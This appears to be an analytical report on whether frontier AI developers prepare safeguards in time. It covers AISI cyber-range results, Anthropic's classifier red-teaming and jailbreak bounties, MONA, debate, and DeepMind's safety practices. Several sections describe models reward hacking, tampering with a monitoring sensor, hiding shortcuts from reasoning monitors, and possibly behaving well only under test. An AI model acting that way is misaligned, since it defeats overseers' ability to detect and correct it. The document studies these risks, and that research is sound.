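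AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the number of runs.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
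| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get from the models. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

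AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven months after its April report. A developer that had taken the first success on The Last Ones as its alert would have had that long to prepare for a model that could break into a well-defended network. That interval happens to match the example above, but it is a single case. The models also came from different companies, so to get this warning, OpenAI would have had to act on a result from Anthropic's model.

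Zero Energy itself gave no warning. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If developers wait for a new test before they start on safeguards, the time spent building the test adds to the lag.

Steady progress can produce something similar to the jump from no successes to complete success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model must get all of them right, with the same probability p of succeeding at each. It completes the attack with probability p³², so a rise in p from about 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to take it from three successes in ten to six in ten. Real attempts are more forgiving because a model can often retry a step. Still, a test that records only complete successes may show almost no progress until late,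 so it helps to count completed steps as well, as AISI did on The Last Ones.

### Protection that takes years

Some protections take much longer to prepare than any of these warnings would allow. The clearest example is security that can stop a state from stealing a model's weights. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for weights. The first should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. The fourth should stop standard operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable ones. RAND judged that no company could then reach the fifth level.

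Google DeepMind uses this scale in its framework. It recommends level 2 for dangerous misuse capabilities, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. It does not recommend level 5 for any of its thresholds.

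Companies can't add the higher security levels to a finished model the way they add a filter. Level 4 may involve isolating the weights, securing data centres more heavily and leaving attackers fewer ways in. Few people should be able to access the weights without someone else's approval, but researchers still need to work with them. Shah and colleagues therefore want companies to build interfaces that support normal research, move the work onto those interfaces, and then harden them against attack. Each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end would save only a limited amount of time.

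In Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, even two or three years was probably too little time to put the strictest protections in place. At the current pace, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles ten times in three years. A warning three years ahead would therefore have to trigger at about a thousandth of the task length considered dangerous. If that length is 160 hours, the trigger would be roughly nine minutes, which the best models passed before March 2025, when the longest horizon was already about an hour. No capability test can give a useful warning for protections that take this long to build, so a company that might need them by 2029 has to start now, based on a forecast.

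Security also has an earlier deadline than most safeguards. Google DeepMind requires adequate security before it develops a dangerous model further, but its safeguards against public misuse only have to be ready by release. Once thieves have the weights, they may be able to remove any safeguards, and the company can't undo the theft.

Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. This makes some sense, because expensive security at one company achieves less if a thief can steal an equivalent model from another. But if every company reasons this way, none has much reason to start early.

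Some of the necessary work is outside the developer's control. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by finding and repairing flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. A developer could offer this help within days, but the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure would still have to test and install the repairs. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

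### Requiring preparation and buying time

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to plan ahead. It applies to companies that sign it, and they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must define tiers of risk and outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the companies must explain their assumptions.

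This should make gaps easier to notice. If a company expects to reach a tier in nine months and lists a safeguard that would take 18 months to build, a regulator can ask why work hasn't begun. But the company could satisfy this part of the Code by outlining its safeguards, without having built or tested any of them.

Another approach is to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for research on the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

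The wait would begin with every new frontier model, even if tests had found no danger, so it would give some protection when tests missed one. It would also restrict an internal use that delaying a model's release does not. But Anthropic's version, as worded, restricts only research that aims to improve future models' capabilities. Engineers could still use the model for other work, and the wait would not help prevent theft of the model.

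*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best available model during the wait, and it is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei's September essay discussed the benefits of gaining a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't achieve that. Even if all 126 days fell between the alert and the danger in the earlier example, the warning would grow only from about seven months to about 11, well short of 18.

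Other critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland expects an international agreement would be necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

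Lifland is asking how long it would take to learn to align superintelligence, which is much harder than deploying a prepared safeguard. Sixty to 90 days could be enough to test an existing monitor, adjust it to the new model and switch it on. It would not be enough to develop a new alignment method, and it would make almost no difference to a security programme that takes years.

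## Do the measures that are quick to deploy work?

Classifiers against misuse have the best test results of any quick measure. They stop most known attacks with little overhead, although skilled attackers still get through with enough effort. There is less evidence on measures against misalignment, and it comes mostly from small experiments. In one training run at Google, an easy fix made a model's cheating harder to detect.

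### Classifiers against misuse

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen both users' prompts and the model's answers. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model turns it into a large set of training examples. The developer can respond quickly to a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

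Anthropic invited 405 people from outside the company to attack a prototype of this system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 of them were active, and they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The most successful participant got answers with roughly the same detail as the unprotected model's to six questions, across all their reports combined.

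The prototype would have been useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore showed that strong protection was possible, but not that a usable product could provide it. The payment rules may also have concealed some weaknesses, since participants earned money for answers with half the detail and had little reason to look for anything stronger. On the other hand, many high-scoring answers exploited the automated grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe these would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

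Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. It tested this version on chemical weapons questions with a fixed set of automated attacks, including methods absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. People usually quote these figures, but no outside participants attacked this version, so the test doesn't show how well it would withstand a determined person who studied the defence and adapted to it.

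A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported new weaknesses in the earlier classifiers and tested three replacements. The paper counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier generation | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary requests refused |
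|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system closely resembles the chain of monitors that Shah and colleagues recommend. A probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier. If the earlier generation added about 24% to the cost of running a model, this system would add less than 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave such a filter out.

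It is less clear how much stronger the new system is. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak, but one attack is too few to estimate a rate. If the new system were as easy to attack as the earlier generation, testers would still have found at most one such attack about 15% of the time. This figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is generous because people learn from their failures. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

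Attacks that get past the filters often make the model less capable. In one test on a set of very hard science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This loss gives some protection today, because a weakened model is less useful for a difficult project. But a stronger model could lose as much and still be capable enough to be dangerous, so developers shouldn't count on this protection lasting.

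Sharma and colleagues make a similar assumption about the attacker. They imagine a project with many steps, in which someone needs help with each one and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers would be

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration and not an estimate, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The result is very sensitive to the probability at each step. At 90% per step, the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 35%. A more capable model might raise the odds by filling gaps from partial answers, and so might a second AI system with weaker safeguards.

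### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

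AISI links this improvement to the kind of measures the anytime approach favours, including safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of newly found weaknesses. But the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems, and it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. AISI also warns that it measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

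More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The amount of work the developer had put into its defences mattered most. A company therefore can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable. The new model could even be easier to attack if the company doesn't also improve the monitor, because a weak monitor may fail to interpret some of what a strong model does.

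Hours of expert time may also become a worse measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated a method, other attackers may need computing power more than expertise.

AISI thinks safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but malicious users can't easily get at it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their own protection. AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, and the buffer lasts only until someone offers a similar capability without them. The cost of building a model of any given ability has fallen quickly. Classifiers can help provide this time, but they are much less useful once people can download an equally capable model, because users can switch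 off any monitors that come with it.

### Training and oversight against misalignment

MONA, the training method that rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of, did well in its first experiments, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in early 2025. They built three tasks in which an agent could get a higher reward by cheating over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. In another, a language model could pass hidden information from one step to the next. The third was a simple grid game in which the agent could interfere with the sensor that monitored it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agents to cheat, but MONA prevented this even though the overseer couldn't detect the cheating.

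MONA's overseer doesn't have to spot a trick, so it can be less capable than the agent, which matters for stronger systems. However, both language-model tasks had only two steps, whereas a current agent may take hundreds, and the researchers designed the tasks around tricks they already understood. MONA also doesn't stop a model from deceiving the overseer within a single step. As models improve, they may do more in one step, and the overseer will find it harder to judge whether a step is useful.

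Researchers have run more tests of debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate did better on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent. Stronger debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate.

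The effect of stronger debaters is the most encouraging result for future systems, because it suggests that added ability helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. The gain was modest, though, and Kenton's team used existing models without training them to debate. Debate is supposed to be useful mainly as a training method, but training would also give a model the most opportunity to learn arguments that persuade a judge without being true.

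### A penalty that hid the problem

Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally penalised that reasoning during training. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, where a model scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

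Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, a measure of how openly it discussed shortcuts, fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

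The first figure alone would have been misleading, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% rise, 126 by the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but seems to have discussed them more briefly or in milder words. A monitor that looked for hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement while cheating got worse.

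In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, the runs were small, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model.

Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 of an effect in this direction. Google presents the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

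This result is awkward for a plan built on measures that fit easily into the pipeline. The penalty was so easy to add that Google added it by mistake, and a company in a hurry might add it on purpose. Its monitor's numbers would quickly improve, but the company would have damaged one of its best sources of warning. Google noticed the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, which supports the advice from Shah and colleagues to check a model with tools that played no part in its training. Such a check is fairly easy for computer code, where a developer can inspect what the program does, but much harder for work that people can't evaluate.

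The evidence so far doesn't show a simple trend between a model's general capability and its control over what it writes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, although newer models are more capable in general. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

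Changes in how models reason could weaken this kind of monitoring too. In December 2025, Shah guessed that it would work for another four or five years. Nine months later, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual sequence of written steps. The written steps would still be of some use, but a monitor that reads only text could miss the rest of the model's thinking.

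### Will quick fixes keep working?

All of these tests used systems weaker than those the anytime approach is ultimately meant for. Critics argue that empirical fixes will fail once models pass some level of capability, and that good results before that point are little evidence of what will happen after it. In the online discussion of the paper by Shah and colleagues, the reader who challenged debate wrote that no study of current systems could show that it would keep working up to AGI and beyond, even if refuting lies now looked easier than telling them. The reader also thought that training on human feedback only hides problems without fixing them, because a capable agent will search for unusual ways to achieve its goal.

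Shah and colleagues reply that, under the continuity assumption, their measures need to cover only what could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", and that they can test the approach as they go. A co-author added in the discussion that one can ask of any alignment plan what happens if it fails and the AI then gets past all the other defences. On this view, a useful objection has to explain how a particular measure would fail.

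Finding and fixing weaknesses works fairly well for misuse, because when an attacker gets past a classifier, somebody can read and grade the resulting answer. Anthropic found weaknesses in its earlier system and within a year had a replacement that was cheaper and probably stronger. A developer can repeat this cycle with each new model, as long as it finds the weaknesses before a dangerous user does.

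The reply is less convincing for misalignment, because testing as you go works only if the tests would reveal the failure, and a misaligned model can pass them. Google's accident shows how training can spoil a test without anybody intending it. A model that recognised tests might also behave well in all of them and badly afterwards. If this ability appeared at one of the "next several scales", good results up to then would provide little reassurance.

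Developers can get some evidence about stronger systems by making today's tests unfairly hard. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the people who attack a safeguard full knowledge of how it works, or loosening its thresholds, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. To test protection against misalignment, testers can prompt or train a model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. A safeguard that passes these harder tests has some margin, but nobody yet knows how many model generations that margin covers. Testers also can't give a model abilities it lacks, only goals and instructions.

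Critics are right that current results don't show that quick measures will work on much more capable AI, but this doesn't make the measures a bad choice for the next generation. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop relying on them, so a developer would need to decide in advance which test result it would treat as a sign that a measure no longer worked, and what it would do then.

### Why inability arguments expire

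A developer can avoid most of these difficulties for a model without dangerous capabilities by making an inability safety case, an argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if someone wanted it to. Google DeepMind made such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Similarly, METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

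The argument is that a model that scores below some level on tests of dangerous capabilities can't cause severe harm, and that this model scores below that level. The second claim is about one model at one time, and AI companies spend enormous sums on making the next model more capable. That model can score above the level even if they don't aim at dangerous abilities, because an AI that is better at programming or biology will usually be more useful to an attacker too.

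AISI's results show that a safety case that relies on models being weak at a task can need replacing within about two years. A model first beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do so. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best ones completed half.

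An inability case can also stop holding when the model hasn't changed. AISI spent two weeks improving the software and tools that let a model act as an agent, and the same model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker could get the same results for less money. A developer should therefore leave a margin below the dangerous level, and test again when outsiders find better ways to use the model. The developer also has to consider whether the tests showed the model's full ability. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon addresses awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

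Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Shah and colleagues call this a red-teamed safety case, because the evidence comes from people who try to break the safeguards. They note that these tests can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to the overall risk. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is clearly better than one that takes 10 minutes, but neither figure measures how many attackers would spend that long or how much harm they could then do. A developer that starts building safeguards only when its inability case no longer holds will be unable to make either argument.

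## Has Google DeepMind kept to its own principle?

Google DeepMind has mostly followed the anytime approach in its research and safeguards. Its interpretability team has moved towards tools the company can use now, and the company runs its latest large model with most of the quick measures Shah and colleagues described in 2025. It is less clear whether the company would hold back a model because a safeguard wasn't ready.

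### From sparse autoencoders to probes

In March 2025, shortly before the paper came out, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, then one of the field's most popular tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to break a model's activations into parts that people can understand. It approximates the activations h as

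h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a pattern learned in training, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. There may be many thousands of patterns, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one piece of text. Researchers hoped that each remaining pattern, or feature, would stand for a single concept.

Smith's team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. An ordinary probe fitted directly to the activations was almost perfect. A detector using only one feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Autoencoders made for chat data closed only about half the gap.

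The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool. The test covered one kind of task, in which researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Autoencoders may be more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues argued more broadly for "pragmatic" interpretability. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now preferred to pick a problem that matters for making AGI safe, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. They still wanted some curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end. This approach is close to the series of short projects that the computer science of anytime algorithms suggests.

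The team justified both decisions mostly by results rather than by short timelines. A team that expected AGI in 2050 might also have dropped a method that performed worse than one needing fewer resources. The decisions fit the anytime principle, but they are weak evidence that the principle caused them.

In January 2026 János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at the company reported that existing probes performed badly when prompts were much longer than the training examples. They designed new probes for long prompts, and their findings helped the company deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The technique went from partly tested to running in a product within about nine months of the 2025 paper.

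### Slow research that continues

The company still does some slower research. In June 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, in idealised environments, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. In principle, someone could recover that model from the agent's choices. This work is close to agent foundations, one of the fields that the 2025 paper left out, though the theorem doesn't explain how to give an agent safe goals.

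In the same month, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind, with Geoffrey Irving, then at AISI, published new rules for debate. The rules are meant to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater can't find the faulty step. They allow the honest side to win without much more computation than its opponent needs. The proof requires a stability assumption, roughly that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each smaller claim seems. Real questions may not always meet this assumption.

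Google DeepMind has also continued some work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of them that outside researchers can use with its open Gemma 3 models. But the company doesn't publish how it divides its safety budget, so these projects show that slow research continues but not how much of it the company funds.

### The safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon

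Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, is the best recent example of the measures in use. Google's safety report on the model lists five groups of mitigations, all with close counterparts in the 2025 paper.

| Mitigations reported for Argon | Closest counterpart in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Model training | Safety training |
| Safeguards and interventions while the model is answering | Classifiers and probes |
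| Monitoring after launch and action against accounts | Monitoring for misuse |
| AI control, through monitoring and prevention | Monitoring for misalignment |
| Trusted access, including the Fairwind Program | Access restrictions for vetted users |

Only the first group necessarily changes the model's weights. The company can adjust the others without retraining the model, which Shah described as the easier way to respond to a problem. The trusted-access scheme also improves readiness, because a company can reuse its system for vetting users when it releases its next model. Debate, the oversight method on which Shah and colleagues planned to spend most effort, is not listed as a separate mitigation.

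Google also tested whether the safeguards covered the relevant dangers and how well they resisted jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Outside organisations ran their own tests of the model.

The company's reliance on reading a model's reasoning may be a weakness. Cheng reports that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. A misaligned model with that control could more easily keep a plan out of the text that monitors read. Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning removes one incentive to hide things, but models could still be able to do so.

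The company has also begun to protect itself from the AI agents its own staff use. In June 2026 its security chief, John Flynn, said that part of a new plan for securing them was already in production (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*).

To decide which dangers need safeguards, Google DeepMind tries to estimate how much a model would help an attacker. For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it studied several high-impact cyberattacks with experts, who estimated the cost of each step and how far foreseeable advances in AI might reduce it. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on finding a flaw in the target's software. An AI that halved the cost of that step would save the attacker 30%, while one that halved the cost of everything else would save only 20%. A company can use estimates like these to decide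 which abilities to test for and which safeguards to build before any model has those abilities.

The Argon report also found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI had automated some parts of it. If that is right, the company still has some time before it needs the tighter security it recommends for models that substantially speed up AI research.

### Shah's account of the strategy

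Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that ordinary methods would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He described these methods as looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning research.

Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but sees no compelling argument that it happens by default. Developers might accidentally train a model to deceive them, for example. But he expected reinforcement learning tasks to last a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is a model that cheats to score well over that period. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Shah accepts that short-term deception might develop into something worse, and he gives little weight to the good behaviour of current models. The problems that first worried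 him, such as supervising reasoning that people can't follow, had barely arisen.

Shah was more relaxed about preparation than the anytime principle might suggest. He expected that if AI began to automate AI research, the same systems could speed up safety research, because the two kinds of work would look very similar. He therefore saw little need to prepare for automated safety research, and thought it more efficient to adapt when the time came. Adapting later could work for the research itself, but only if the company gives safety a large enough share of its computing power. Monitors that can catch sabotage would also have to be ready before the company could trust the results.

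Shah does put a lot of weight on such monitors. He expected the company to argue in the medium term that Gemini was safe from misalignment in internal use mainly because its safeguards would contain a misaligned model. According to Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Shah said the most useful outside research for his company had come from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies such safeguards. Redwood had provided a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different monitoring arrangements, and a clear distinction between models a developer can trust and those it can't.

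The team's hiring had also changed over the previous year or two. It needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. This is probably the strongest sign in the interview that the team takes readiness seriously, since the 2025 paper's main gap was between techniques that fit the pipeline and techniques that developers had built and tested.

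Shah doesn't want companies to promise particular safety measures far in advance, because research may show that a measure is useless or harmful. He also thinks such promises don't bind companies, since they can drop them later. In his view, Google's caution about promising anything makes its statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But outsiders can't easily check a plan that can change at any time, so Shah proposes giving expert auditors enough access to see what a company does.

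### Conduct at releases

Google has become more punctual about publishing safety information. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of the model's design and testing, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge. Google published the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's card 13 October 2026, the day of Argon's general release.

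Google released Argon to cybersecurity defenders on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*) and to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Giving defenders access first follows the paper's advice to use AI to strengthen society's defences. Thirteen days may be enough for defenders to find some flaws in their software, but many organisations would need longer to test and install the repairs.

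Google DeepMind's release schedule leaves limited time for testing. Its cards for three successive versions of its smaller Flash model are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, about three weeks apart. Frequent releases give the safety team more chances to include a change to the weights, but each change gets less testing. Shah said that companies try to launch a finished model as soon as they can, which puts pressure on anyone running pre-release tests to finish quickly. His team can ask for more time, within limits.

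Shah thinks it is fine to rely on tests of the previous model, or on tests from a month earlier, for dangerous capabilities if the alert threshold leaves a big enough safety buffer. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 21% in a month. A buffer of one doubling would therefore easily cover a month of average progress, but it might not cover a large jump between two models.

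This reasoning doesn't work for a model's inclinations, which can change sharply between versions, as Shah acknowledged. In 2025 the company's pre-launch tests of inclinations mostly concerned present-day harms, such as incitement to violence or help with suicide notes, and Shah said it wouldn't launch a model that did badly enough on them. The Argon report also assesses cheating, gaming of instructions and overreach, which are closer to the misalignment discussed in the 2025 paper. But a misaligned model could do the most damage inside the company, where it has more permissions, and staff may use a model well before its public release.

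The company has also published two new versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since the 2025 paper, in September 2025 and April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version was the only one to appear without a press release. Outside reviewers of the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found it unusually explicit about its argument, its dependence on test results and some of the ways it could fail. A safety case affects a release only if the company is prepared to act on a bad result, and the reviewers advised anyone assessing one to ask which decisions it is meant to support.

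### Is leadership the bottleneck?

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader was pleased that Google DeepMind had described an anytime plan but doubted that better plans were what the company most needed. The reader thought the main obstacle was getting the company's leaders to agree to "moderately costly things", and later said the same about Anthropic.

Shah's account supports part of this criticism. His team can advise but has no veto. If Shah thinks a model shouldn't launch, he takes the concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she passes the recommendation up, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it. Shah didn't think safety staff should see themselves as the company's adversaries, and said his job was to give decision-makers the right information.

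Shah attributes the slow pace to the difficulty of changing Gemini without disrupting its other requirements, not to a lack of concern for safety. He advised outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic and to show them exactly what to do and why it wouldn't harm anything else they care about.

These explanations are compatible. The technical difficulty is real, but leaders decide how many engineers work on it, how long a launch can wait and how much performance the company will give up. According to Wiblin's summary, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time of the interview. But DeepMind had funded an AGI safety team since before Shah joined, and he pointed out that it didn't have to.

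Argon's safeguards are also evidence of support from leadership, but many of them are probably cheap. Anthropic's tests suggest that probes and classifiers now cost little to run, and a 13-day staged release delays revenue only briefly. The criticism is about larger sacrifices. Better tests would be whether the company keeps a model's reasoning readable when a less readable design performs better, pays for strong security before its rivals do, or delays a major model because a safeguard isn't ready. The Frontier Safety Framework's exception for cases where rivals have weaker security suggests that the company's willingness to make such sacrifices depends partly on its competitors.

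Auditors of the kind Shah favours could check how often the safety team recommended a delay or an expensive change and how often leaders agreed.

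## Does Anthropic follow the same principle?

Anthropic has never stated an anytime principle or said that its main plan should consist of measures it can deploy quickly. In practice, it has come close to following the principle on misuse. In 2025 it built safeguards against biological weapons before it knew whether any of its models needed them. It is less prepared for misalignment and for theft by state hackers, and in 2026 it withdrew a general promise to hold models back until its safeguards were adequate.

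### Planning for difficulty instead of dates

Shah and colleagues call Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the published discussion closest to their own. Anthropic expected AI to have enormous effects, possibly within a decade, and wanted to spread its research over three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and safety research is useful mainly as evidence that the world should not build one.

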